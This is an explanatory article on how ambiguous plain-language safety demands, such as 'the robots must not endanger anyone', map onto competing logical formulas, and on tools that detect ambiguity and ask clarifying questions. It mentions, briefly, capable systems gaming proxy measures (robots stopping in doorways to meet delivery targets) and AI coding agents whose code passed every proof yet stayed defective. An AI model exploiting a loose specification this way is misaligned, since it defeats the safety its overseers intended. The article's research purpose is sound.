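# Ambiguity in everyday safety demands and clarifying questions generated by machines

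## From an everyday safety demand to a formula

A safety requirement states what a machine must or must not do so that people are not harmed. Most requirements start as sentences in ordinary language, but a computer cannot check a machine's behaviour against such a sentence. It needs a formula, which is a statement in a logical language where every symbol has one fixed meaning. Translating the sentence into a formula is called formalization, and so is the result. An ordinary sentence often has more than one reasonable meaning, or reading, and different readings lead to formulas that permit different behaviour. Human developers settle many such cases by knowing the field and talking to the client. Now that language models write formulas from plain English, researchers are building software that finds the competing readings and asks people which one they meant.

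The choice of formula matters most when someone plans to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because the proof shows only that the system satisfies the formula. If the formula misses what people wanted, the proof can still be valid, but it does not guarantee the safety they asked for.

### The town and its robots

Suppose the residents of a town say of its delivery robots, "The robots must not endanger anyone." People in Chicago have a similar worry about the delivery robots that two companies run on the city's sidewalks. In late November 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported a petition against them with over 700 signatures. One man had stumbled over a robot, struck an eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, a woman describes a robot driving into the back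 of her leg, and another resident complains that waiting robots take up much of the sidewalk. The operators told CBS News that their robots cannot exceed 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. Everyone here, including the operators, could agree to the residents' sentence, but they would not all agree to the same formula for it.

The formulas use nine pieces of notation. The time symbols come from temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about when things happen. Times are in seconds.

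| Symbol | Read as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∀ | for every | ∀r Lit(r): every robot has its lights on |
| ∃ | there is at least one | ∃r Stuck(r): at least one robot is stuck |
| ¬ | not | ¬Stuck(r): robot r is not stuck |
| ∧ | and | Stuck(r) ∧ Lit(r): r is stuck and has its lights on |
| → | if … then | Dark → Lit(r): if it is dark, r has its lights on |
| G | always, from now on | G Lit(r): r has its lights on at every moment |
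| F | eventually, at some moment from now on | F Home(r): r gets home sooner or later |
| G[0,30] and F[0,30] | throughout the next 30 seconds; at some moment in the next 30 seconds | F[0,30] Home(r): r gets home within 30 seconds |
| Pr(…) | the probability that … | Pr(F Home(r)) ≥ 0.99: r gets home with a probability of at least 99% |

(An "if … then" formula counts as true whenever its first half is false. In daylight the lighting rule holds whatever the lights do.)

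An engineer who thinks of danger as something a robot does might write the no-collision formula, where RunsInto(r,p) means that robot r drives into person p:

G ∀r ∀p ¬RunsInto(r,p)

In English: at every moment, for every robot and every person, the robot is not driving into the person. A hospital doctor might care less about who moved and more about who bleeds, which gives the no-injury formula:

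G ¬∃r ∃p (Touches(r,p) ∧ Injured(p))

There is never a robot and a person such that the robot is touching the person and the person is suffering an injury. An insurer would probably point out that "endanger" is a word about risk and propose the low-risk formula. Here Starts(r) means that robot r begins a manoeuvre, and pulling up to wait counts as one:

G ∀r ∀p (Starts(r) → Pr(F[0,30] (Touches(r,p) ∧ Injured(p))) ≤ 0.0001)

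Whenever a robot begins a manoeuvre, the chance that any given person is hurt by contact with it within 30 seconds is at most one in ten thousand.

If the Chicago stumble happened in the town, a robot would stop at the kerb to wait for a gap in the traffic, and twenty seconds later a man would trip over it and cut an eyelid. The no-collision formula permits this because the robot was standing still. The low-risk formula also permits it, provided that people trip over waiting robots rarely enough. The no-injury formula forbids it. The low-risk and no-collision formulas differ when there is a near miss, such as a robot shooting across the path of a running child and missing by a hand's breadth. Nobody is hurt, but the chance of injury when the robot set off was far above one in ten thousand, so only the low-risk formula forbids the manoeuvre.

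All three translations are plausible, but each has consequences that some residents would reject. A robot can satisfy the no-collision formula by stopping whenever it is unsure, even in the middle of the pavement. Only a robot locked in its depot can be certain to satisfy the no-injury formula, because on a public street a pedestrian can always trip. Under the low-risk formula, a fleet that makes ten thousand manoeuvres a day, each beside one pedestrian, could hurt one person a day on average and still comply.

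### Proof against a written specification

These differences matter because of a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that an AI system may meet conditions in use that no tester tried. For systems whose failure would do great harm, they want the sort of quantitative assurance that society already demands of aircraft and nuclear plants.

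The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that predicts the results of the system's actions. A safety specification is a formula in the world model's variables that the system must satisfy. A verifier is a procedure that proves the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

Their formal version shows how the parts depend on each other. The robot's policy, π, is a rule that turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into a choice of next action, possibly a random one. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because there may be no single trustworthy probability for some things, such as what a pedestrian will do. The specification, ψ, takes a policy and a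 world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the no-collision formula, the natural choice is the lowest probability that no robot ever drives into anyone, taken across all the distributions the world model allows. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range fixed beforehand, say above 0.99999.

ψ works on the world model, so it can only refer to things the model contains. A model with positions and speeds is enough for the no-collision formula, but the no-injury formula needs a model that can represent a cut eyelid.

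The framework allows for error in the world model. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proved to satisfy the specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90%. The calculation has no term for the chance that ψ is the wrong formula. If the town wanted protection from badly parked robots and the engineers proved the no-collision formula, parked robots could still injure people even though the proof was correct.

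This already happens in verified software. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI coding agents wrote security software together with its specifications, and an automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 of the statements that needed proof. The software still had defects, including a module in which the agent had swapped two fields in the recipe for an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had written down the order of the fields as a property to prove. The opening exchange with another computer appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed.

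Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, measured how much room such specifications leave. One of their examples is a program that works out how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns zero also passes verification. On a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the other returns 0. Of 3,910 verified programs in two benchmark collections, 3,323 (85%) had specifications that permit different outputs for the same input. This is not an estimate of how often safety specifications are wrong. A specification may leave outputs open on purpose, and the residents certainly want to leave the robots free to choose their routes. But the count does show that a passed proof alone is very weak evidence that the formula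 captures what its author cared about.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways a formula can fail to match what the user intends. The formula is too permissive if it allows behaviour the user does not intend to allow, and too strict if it rules out behaviour the user does. The paper calls these errors "unsound" and "incomplete" respectively, but *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the two terms the other way round, so plain words are safer. A formula can be both too permissive and too strict. The no-collision formula is both if residents object to the stumble, which it allows, but wouldn't mind a gentle nudge in a crowd, which it forbids.

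A solver can compare two formulas with each other but not with the intended set, because, as Dai and colleagues put it, only the user knows that set. Lahiri draws the same conclusion from a much simpler request than the residents': "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." Applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Each reading has its own exact condition, and the wording doesn't show which one the user wanted, so somebody has to ask.

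### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications other than hand-written formulas, and they rank the options from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column shows their scale applied to the town.

| Level | What serves as the specification | For the delivery robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The operator simply sends the robots out |
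| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Residents watch trial runs and give marks |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies the residents' sentence to each run |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited, tractable properties | The no-collision formula |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | The no-injury formula, with a trained network deciding what counts as "Injured" |
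| 5 | Formulas built from parts that an AI writes and humans audit | An AI drafts rules for kerbs, crossings and crowds, and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Experts write out every way in which a robot can endanger someone |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The residents' sentence along with everything else they value |

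At level 2, nobody has to translate anything, but the ambiguity remains. The language model resolves it case by case, where no resident can see, and perhaps differently from one day to the next. From level 3 upwards, somebody has to commit to a reading. Clarifying questions seem most useful at level 5, because an AI can draft far more formulas than experts could write by hand, and the people who audit them need some way to recognise whether a draft matches what they meant.

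In simple settings, designers of automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, for instance for collision avoidance in robotics. The work gets harder as the setting becomes more open and the specification has to cover words like "harm", which are difficult to define at all. Substituting something easier to measure is risky, because a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for that measure. For example, a robot optimised to deliver quickly without collisions will stop in doorways where that helps it meet those targets.

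The definition allows a guarantee to be based on a single specification, a set of them, or a probability distribution over several, so the town could in principle hold its robots to more than one reading at once.

The proposal's best-known test bed, a British government programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed course. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme is turning towards general tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis from May 2026, programme director Ammann gives two reasons: AI advanced faster than anticipated in the 2024 plan, and timely international agreement to release powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The specification problem remains and may be more pressing under the new plan. Ammann argues that as AI takes over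 the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to read these most carefully. The aims listed in the thesis therefore include tools that help people put their requirements into words, including when their knowledge is tacit or spread over several parties.

### Three ways for a sentence to fall short of a formula

Not every gap between a sentence and a formula is an ambiguity, and the remedies differ.

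Ambiguity means that a sentence has two or more distinct readings. "Robots must give way to cyclists and pedestrians on the pavement" may cover only those cyclists who are on the pavement, or it may cover cyclists everywhere. These are two different formulas:

G ∀r ∀x ((Cyclist(x) ∧ OnPavement(x)) → GivesWay(r,x))

G ∀r ∀x (Cyclist(x) → GivesWay(r,x))

The two readings of the demand differ when a robot is about to cross a road and a cyclist is on it. The speaker usually had one reading in mind and can say which.

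A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. "Robots must slow down near the playground" has only one reading. Two metres away is near and two kilometres away is not, but for some distances in between the speaker has no answer, and thinking longer would not produce one. A formula still needs a number, so the town has to decide where to draw the line. Asking "which did you mean?" would not settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly call "harm" a vague predicate because people dispute whether someone in an edge case was harmed.

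Missing detail is information that the formula needs but the sentence leaves out. "A robot that blocks the pavement must move aside" gives no deadline, though it is neither ambiguous nor especially vague. The formula G ∀r (Blocks(r) → F[0,30] ¬Blocks(r)) allows 30 seconds, a limit its writer chose. Lahiri treats requests to software as normally incomplete from the start.

The residents' sentence has all three problems. "Endanger" is ambiguous because it could refer to injuries or to risk. It is also vague about how much risk counts as danger. No resident mentioned the period over which to count the risk, and probably none of them thought of it.

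Turning the residents' sentence into a formula they would stand behind takes several steps in order. The first is to identify the sources of different readings in grammar, in word meanings, and in exceptions and new cases that nobody put into the rule. Software then has to detect that a particular sentence has more than one plausible reading. Next, it needs a question that a person without training in logic can answer. An obvious basis for that question is a distinguishing case, a concrete situation that one formula allows and another forbids. (Dalrymple and colleagues suggest in passing that AI systems could generate such cases.) The answer then has to change the formula in the way the respondent intended. The questions must also stop at some point, because residents have limited time and some of their disagreements are not about wording.

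## Kinds of ambiguity in requirements and the damage they do

Software developers have long had reason to study how one sentence can have several meanings. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a survey of businesses in which 71.8% of the documents used for requirements analysis were in everyday language and only 5.3% in a formal one. The handbook treats software requirements together with legal contracts because both have to settle what somebody must do in situations that have not yet arisen. The table applies its classification of ambiguity, which researchers still use, to the town's delivery robots.

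| Kind | Where the readings come from | A safety sentence | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "The red button must turn off the alarm" | It silences the alarm this time, or disables it for good |
| Syntactic | The words can group in more than one way | "Robots must stop for people with flashing lights" | The people carry the lights, or the robots flash theirs as they stop |
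| Semantic | Words and grammar are clear, but the logical form is not | "Every robot must answer to a supervisor" | One supervisor for the whole fleet, or perhaps a different one for each robot |
| Pragmatic | The meaning depends on the context | "Robots must warn pedestrians before they cross" | Before the robots cross, or before the pedestrians do |
| Software-engineering | Only someone who knows the field or the project sees a second reading | "The lid never opens while the robot is moving" | A fact about a mechanical lock, or an instruction to the programmers |
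| Language error | The writer breaks a rule of the language | "Every robot must have their stop button" | One button each, or one button for all of them |
| Vagueness | One meaning without a sharp boundary | "Robots must be quiet at night" | One reading, with borderline levels of noise |
| Generality | One meaning that covers many different cases | "Robots must stop for dogs" | One reading, for dogs of every breed and size |

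Generality is in the table because people easily mistake it for ambiguity. Berry and colleagues compare "Sue is visiting her cousin" with "We finally reached the bank". The cousin may be a man or a woman, and neither speaker nor listener has to decide which. But both must take "bank" to mean the same thing, either a riverbank or a financial institution. A formula can therefore use a general word unchanged. Nobody needs to ask the residents which dogs they meant unless guide dogs are to get special treatment.

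Syntactic ambiguity can arise when a phrase could attach to different parts of a sentence, as in the flashing lights example, or when a description could apply to one or both of the things joined by "and", as in the example of cyclists and pedestrians on the pavement. Missing words can also make a sentence ambiguous. "Robots must give children more room than adults" probably compares how robots treat the two groups, but it could also mean that robots must keep further away from children than adults do. The semantic example is ambiguous because "every" and "a" can appear in either order in a formula. This is a problem of scope, which also affects plurals and "all".

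Berry and colleagues added language errors to the list from their own experience. They hold strict views on correct English, and many careful writers would defend the "their" in the table. Whichever usage is correct, two people understand each other if they both follow the strict rules or both ignore them, but a strict writer and a relaxed reader may not. Strictly, "I only saw one movie today" means that the speaker saw the movie but didn't hear it, as might happen on a flight without headphones. Most listeners would take it to mean that the speaker saw just one movie.

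### One word, several meanings

Linguists distinguish two kinds of lexical ambiguity, homonymy and polysemy. Homonyms are unrelated words that look and sound the same, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money. A polysemous word has several related meanings with a common origin, as "green" can describe a colour, an unripe fruit or an inexperienced person. Homonyms seldom cause trouble in requirements because the wrong meaning usually makes the sentence nonsensical. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, regard polysemy as a much larger problem, since related meanings often fit the same sentence and a reader needs detailed context to choose between them. They quote a count from the Oxford English Dictionary that gives the 500 most used English words an average of 23 meanings each.

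Their example of an alarm that a button "turns off" comes from the requirements for an electronic toy, but the same words could easily appear in a safety rule. Let Pressed(r) mean that somebody presses the red button on robot r, and Sounding(r) that its alarm is sounding. If the button only silences the current alarm, the formula is

G ∀r (Pressed(r) → F[0,1] ¬Sounding(r))

Within a second of any press, the alarm falls silent. If the button disables the alarm, the formula has one more symbol:

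G ∀r (Pressed(r) → F[0,1] G ¬Sounding(r))

Under the disabling formula, the alarm falls silent within a second and stays silent forever. Suppose a resident presses the button because a robot is blaring at a parked van, and an hour later the same robot's brakes fail above a crossing. The disabling formula forbids the robot to sound a warning, although the silencing formula would allow it.

A whole class of words has this double meaning of a passing or a lasting state. Linguists call such a pattern systematic polysemy, and Berry and colleagues describe others that matter just as much for safety. Many nouns name both an activity and its result. If "delivery" in "a robot must not abandon a delivery" means the trip, the robot has to continue even when the way ahead looks dangerous, but if it means the parcel, the robot may turn back as long as it takes the parcel with it. An adjective can describe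 what something is doing or what it can do, so a rule that keeps "fast robots" off the pavement may or may not apply to a powerful machine that is moving slowly. "That robot" can mean a single machine or a model, so when a robot injures someone and the rule says to withdraw "that robot", the operator may have to take one machine off the streets or several hundred.

### Readings that only an expert sees

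The standard example of ambiguity in software engineering is an instruction to shut off the pumps of a water tank if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This has one meaning when the water is still. When waves make the level rise and fall, the condition could apply to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares) or the minimum. If four measurements are 106, 99, 107 and 104 metres, the mean is 104, the median 105 and the root mean square just over 104, so the pumps must stop under any of these three interpretations. They keep running if the condition applies to the minimum, which is 99.

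The engineers who built the system assumed the minimum without noticing they had made a choice. Large, fast waves could then raise the water dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. Berry and colleagues admit they saw no ambiguity either, because the text did not mention the waves.

The sentence about the robot's lid is modelled on another example from Kamsties and colleagues, in which lift doors "never open" unless the lift is standing at the floor. Such a sentence could describe the machinery or set a requirement for the software. Under the proposal to prove AI systems safe, a fact about a lock belongs in the world model, and a requirement for the software belongs in the specification. If an engineer mistakenly puts the requirement in the world model, the verifier assumes that the lid stays shut, and the proof can succeed for software that opens it at full speed.

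Kamsties and colleagues report 54 ambiguities in one requirements document that only a reader who knew the project could notice, and 4 that anyone attentive to language could. The ratio depends partly on definitions, because they count polysemy such as "turned off" among the 54, while the later handbook classes it as linguistic. The counts come from a single document, but they suggest that checking grammar alone would miss most ambiguities.

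### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

Almost any sentence can be read in more than one way, but this usually does no harm because readers settle on the same meaning. In *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, Chantree (2007) calls an ambiguity nocuous, or harmful, if readers differ too much about how to read it, and innocuous if they largely agree. An ambiguity is acknowledged when readers see both meanings and cannot tell which is right. It is unacknowledged when each reader settles on one meaning without realizing that others chose differently, which is more dangerous because nobody thinks to ask. Berry and colleagues use the term unconscious disambiguation for the underlying habit of taking the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one.

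Chantree measured agreement among judges using phrases, taken from real requirements documents, in which "and" or "or" made it unclear which words a description applied to. In one, a system would be "implemented and executed on the … platform", where the platform could apply to both activities or only to the executing. The judges were academics who worked in computing, and they saw each phrase without the surrounding text. They could apply the description to both joined items, apply it to one, or mark the phrase as ambiguous enough to mislead.

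Each phrase went to 17 judges, a number that came from a short calculation. If N judges merely tossed a coin between two readings, the probability that at most M of them would land on a given side is

(C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,M)) / 2ᴺ

where C(N,m) is the number of ways to pick m judges out of N. A pilot had rarely produced more than two careless answers per phrase, so Chantree set M to 2. For eleven judges the result is 67/2048, or 3.3%, which is under the usual limit of 5%, while ten judges would give 5.5%. The pilot also suggested that about a third of all answers would be "ambiguous" and so support neither reading. Chantree therefore multiplied eleven by one and a half and rounded up.

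Whether a phrase counts as nocuous depends on an adjustable threshold of agreement. If 65% of judges choose the same reading, the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 60% and nocuous at 70%. Writers of safety-critical documents would set the threshold high. The result also depends on how undecided judges are counted. Suppose 65% choose one reading, 20% choose the other, and 15% call the phrase ambiguous. At a threshold of 70%, the phrase is nocuous if the undecided judges count as dissenters, but innocuous if they are excluded, because 76.5% of the remaining judges agree.

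Chantree also wrote heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a computer can use to predict the judges' verdicts. One checks how often the joined words appear as a pair in a 100-million-word collection of British English. "Fish and chips" is so common that readers of "I always eat fish and chips on Friday" probably treat it as a unit and apply "on Friday" to both. Other heuristics compare the joined phrases by their usage, word endings or length. With suitable thresholds, the combined heuristics improved accuracy by 28% over the baselines. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, applied the same approach to pronouns and other words that refer back to something.

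The definition measures only whether readers agree with one another, so it misses cases where they all agree on a meaning the writer did not intend. This matters for safety demands because seventeen computing academics could all misread a resident's sentence in the same way.

### How much harm it does

Kamsties and colleagues warn that a customer and a developer can read the same requirement differently without noticing, so the developer builds the wrong system while believing that it follows the document. Writing the requirement in logic does not expose the mistake. An engineer who unconsciously picks the wrong reading produces what Kamsties and colleagues call an "unambiguously wrong" formula, and the client's experts often cannot read the notation well enough to object. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give the same warning for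 safety-critical fields.

Damage was surprisingly mild in the best attempt to measure how often it actually happens, rather than whether it can. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, a thesis that Berry supervised, Ribeiro (2016) looked for types of ambiguity that survive repeated inspection because readers resolve them without noticing. They include misplaced words like "only" and "also", unclear pronouns and certain plurals. Three industrial specifications contained an average of one such ambiguity per 15.38 pages, ranging from one in 3.33 pages to one in 56, and the teams had missed them all. Ribeiro then showed each project's chief requirements engineer the cases that could do the most damage. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had all resolved them in the same way. Ribeiro concluded that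 these teams' ordinary process was enough to prevent damage, and that for these projects it would have been cheapest not to look for the ambiguities at all.

That reassurance comes from people who worked on the same projects and discussed them with each other. Ribeiro interviewed the chief engineers but not the people who would use the products, so the result is little evidence of whether users shared the engineers' reading. A resident who types a demand into a translation tool has even less protection, because a language model interprets the demand without any context from project meetings, and no inspections follow unless someone builds them in. A model trained on huge amounts of ordinary English may well interpret "only" and "they" as most residents do, so some of the reassurance could apply to these types of ambiguity. It is much less likely to apply to the lid or the waves, where the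 right reading depends on facts about one particular machine.

The meaning of what customers say depends heavily on context. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi simulated 34 interviews in which 11 experts from fields such as medicine and art history and 7 software engineers described products they would like to have. The same analyst conducted every interview and collected 232 remarks that seemed ambiguous, including those the analyst could not interpret at all. Vague terms, the word "all" and unclear pronouns caused some of the ambiguity, but most of it came from context, above all from what the analyst already believed about the product and the field. With the experts from outside software, the analyst could not make sense of the wording in 30% of the ambiguous remarks, and in another 21% the apparent meaning conflicted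 with the analyst's understanding of the field.

Misunderstandings that went unnoticed at the time made up 7% of the cases with outside experts and 1% with software engineers. One mother wanted an automatic baby swing with "novelty in the movement". The analyst took this to mean changes of speed, until a later remark revealed that she meant changes of direction. The study could count such a case only if something later in the conversation exposed it, so the true share may be higher.

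Ferrari and colleagues also found that ambiguity can be useful. One customer wanted to know when the next bus would come but also asked to see where it was, which puzzled the analyst. The customer wanted to tell whether the bus was far away or stuck in traffic, in order to travel another way if the roads were jammed. In both groups, more than 90% of the ambiguous remarks led to something relevant that the customer had not said or had not yet thought of. Ferrari and colleagues warn against generalizing from these figures because they ran the interviews and classified the remarks themselves. But if the pattern holds, a clarifying question can reveal needs missing from every candidate formula.

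Laws pose a different problem, because the engineer can neither rewrite the text nor question its author. Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, gave 17 graduate students 50 minutes to examine part of a US regulation on electronic health records. On average, each student marked 33.47 ambiguities in the 104 lines. The count includes missing detail and vagueness, which was the most frequent type at an average of 9.82. Thirteen students thought the drafters had deliberately left "emergency" undefined in a rule on emergency access to records. Drafters have reason to do this, since a law that requires "reasonable" encryption will outlast one that names a particular method.

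The students found many ambiguities but often disagreed about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.32 on the number and types of ambiguity in each paragraph, and only 0.04 on whether a paragraph was free of ambiguity. Students who leaned towards law or business reported 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, who reported 1.8 times as many cases of missing detail as the law and business group. The students also caught subtle ambiguities that Massey and colleagues had missed despite studying the text many times.

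### Software that flags ambiguous sentences

Such low agreement is awkward for anyone who builds a detector, because there is no undisputed list of ambiguous sentences to train or test it on. The most effective check that Kamsties and colleagues know of needs no list. Several people each write down what a requirement means to them, and differing answers reveal the ambiguity. With human readers this is affordable only for small sets of requirements. (Language models now make something similar cheap by translating a sentence several times and comparing the formulas.)

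For most of the field's history, software searched for words and sentence patterns that can cause ambiguity, such as "as possible", "all" or a pronoun that could refer to either of two earlier nouns. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*, proposed a tool that would first score every sentence on a set of ambiguity measures to identify those likely to be ambiguous. Such tools tend to report far more ambiguities than people notice. Some avoid this by choosing a default reading, but Kamsties and colleagues point out that the tool then misreads the sentence much as an inattentive person would.

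Knowledge of the field reduces the false alarms. *Using domain-specific corpora for improved handling of ambiguity in requirements* describes a program that collects Wikipedia articles on a document's subject and uses them to determine which words belong together. On 20 industrial documents, this made the program significantly more accurate at detecting and interpreting syntactic ambiguities. Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware large language models for ambiguity detection in requirements*, found a similar benefit for language models. They planted defects in NASA's requirements for the James Webb Space Telescope, and the models were better at telling ambiguous requirements from acceptable ones when given background knowledge about the domain.

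*Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs* (Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three sets of requirements from industry. Including ten relevant, already classified examples in the prompt raised performance by 20.2% on average compared with giving no examples. Eight industry experts rated the models' explanations 3.84 out of 5 for qualities such as naturalness and usefulness. These ratings show that the experts liked the explanations, but not that anyone would have misread the requirements.

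Results from 2026 are mixed. *ClarifySTL* (2026), a system for translating requirements into a temporal logic, has separate detectors for vagueness and ambiguity, and both beat ordinary language models and non-expert users. For pragmatic ambiguity, Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, report a best average recall (the share of ambiguous requirements that the detector finds) of 0.75. They tested four small models, so the best current models would probably do better. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a test of language models on programming tasks, the main problem was false alarms, as only about half of the requirements that the models flagged were ambiguous. A program that flags every requirement would do equally well on that measure if half of the requirements in the test were ambiguous.

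Research has also concentrated on the kinds of ambiguity that are easiest to find. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Torres, Antonelli and Thomas, reviews 41 studies of automated methods published up to 2025. Lexical ambiguity appears in 56% of them and software-engineering ambiguity in 24%. None deals with the confusion in the lid example between a fact about the machinery and a task for the programmer. Hand-written rules appear in 71% of the studies and modern language models in 15%. Most of the methods inspect finished documents, and only 24% of the studies apply to the residents' stage, when people are still explaining what they want.

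A label warning the residents that "The robots must not endanger anyone" is ambiguous would not help them much, because they would still have to work out what the competing readings are. The models in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* were noticeably worse at locating and resolving an ambiguity than at reporting that there was one.

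## Scope: how "every", "not", "must" and "can" combine

"Every robot must answer to a supervisor" is ambiguous in scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "every" or "a" governs. English often leaves scope open, but a formula can't, because its symbols stand in a fixed order and each governs what follows it, so anyone translating the sentence into a formula has to pick a scope. "Not", "and", "if", "must", "can", "always" and "the risk of" create the same kind of ambiguity, and almost every safety demand contains at least one of them.

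### One supervisor or several

Take the demand "Every robot must be watched by a supervisor", and let Watches(s,r) mean that supervisor s is watching robot r. If different robots may have different supervisors, the formula is

G ∀r ∃s Watches(s,r)

If a single supervisor has to watch the whole fleet, ∃ moves in front of ∀:

G ∃s ∀r Watches(s,r)

Linguists call a reading that follows the order of the words the surface reading, and one that reverses it the inverse reading. Listeners use what they know about the world, in part, to choose between them. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, compare "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event". The two sentences have the same structure, but people imagine many burgers in the first and only one event in the second.

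"Always" adds another choice, because G acts like "for every moment". "Someone is always watching" can mean that at each moment somebody is watching (G ∃s), or that the same person is watching at every moment (∃s G). When the demand involves robots, supervisors and moments, it has four possible formulas, and three staffing plans are enough to distinguish them.

| Formula | Two people split the fleet and hand over to two others at noon | One person watches the whole fleet and hands over at noon | Each robot has its own watcher, who never looks away |
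|---|---|---|---|
| G ∀r ∃s Watches(s,r) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| G ∃s ∀r Watches(s,r) | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| ∀r ∃s G Watches(s,r) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| ∃s G ∀r Watches(s,r) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last formula requires one supervisor who watches every robot and never looks away. When the supervisors are people, who have to sleep, nobody would think of that reading or the one above it. All four readings are realistic if the supervisors are monitoring programs.

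Any arrangement that satisfies the last formula also satisfies the other three, so an engineer who is unsure might choose it to be safe. That would be a mistake if the residents were worried about divided attention, because they may have wanted a separate supervisor for each of the two hundred robots, and the formula requires one supervisor to watch them all.

### Plurals: each robot or all of them together

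"Robots on the footbridge must not weigh more than 200 kilograms" could limit the weight of each robot or of all of them together:

G ∀r (OnBridge(r) → Weight(r) ≤ 200)

G (TotalWeight ≤ 200)

TotalWeight is the combined weight of the robots on the bridge at that moment. The formula about each robot gives the distributive reading, and the one about the group gives the collective reading. Three 90-kilogram robots satisfy the distributive formula but may still bring down the bridge.

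Berry and Kamsties (2005), in *The syntactically dangerous all and plural in specifications*, treat such problems of grammar as symptoms of an ambiguity in meaning. Lecture slides by Berry (2007), *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, illustrate the plural with "Students enroll in six courses per term" and "Students enroll in hundreds of courses per term". Readers have to use their knowledge of universities, rather than the grammar, to work out that six is the number for each student and hundreds the number for the whole student body. They may know less about footbridges. Berry recommends writing "each student" for individuals and keeping the plural for the group. This works when the writer and reader both know the convention, but the residents don't know it.

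"All" is just as treacherous. (It also has a weakness unrelated to scope: a University of Waterloo project page warns that requirements with "all", "never" or "always" are often untrue as they stand, and unstated exceptions are one way for that to happen.) Berry finds three readings of "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch". Each light may have a switch to itself, all the lights may share one, or each light may have exactly one switch that other lights are free to share. For the reading where each light has a switch to itself, the slides give the formula

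∀y ∃!x (x is the on-off switch of y)

where y ranges over the lights in a room and ∃! means "there is exactly one". But this formula is also true if all the lights share one switch, so it actually expresses the reading that permits sharing. To rule sharing out, the formula needs an extra clause saying that no two lights have the same switch. Even an expert on this very ambiguity can slip when writing the formula. With robots and emergency stops in place of lights and switches, the town could receive a valid proof that every robot has exactly one stop button, while one button at the depot serves the entire fleet.

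The number of readings grows quickly when a sentence has two plurals. Schwertel, in *Controlling Plural Ambiguities in Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, works through "Four men lift three tables". The men can act together or separately, and the tables can be lifted together or separately, which makes four combinations. Either plural can take scope over the other, which doubles the count to eight, but scope makes no difference when the men act together and the tables are lifted together, so seven remain. In an eighth reading, the sentence means only that four men and three tables were involved in total, in whatever groups. Schwertel adds that people hardly perceive many of these readings without training in formal semantics. Software that asked residents about every reading logic permits would mostly ask about meanings that nobody had in mind.

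Attempto Controlled English, a subset of English for software specifications, avoids the questions by restricting the language so that a program can translate each sentence into exactly one formula. Earlier words always take scope over later ones. Schwertel's proposed extension treats "Three girls lift a table" as a joint effort unless the writer inserts "each" after "girls". The program then shows writers a paraphrase of its interpretation, so they can rephrase the sentence if the interpretation is wrong. This approach might suit engineers, but the language bans "must" and "can", so the residents could not enter their safety demands as they say them.

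### "Not" with "and"

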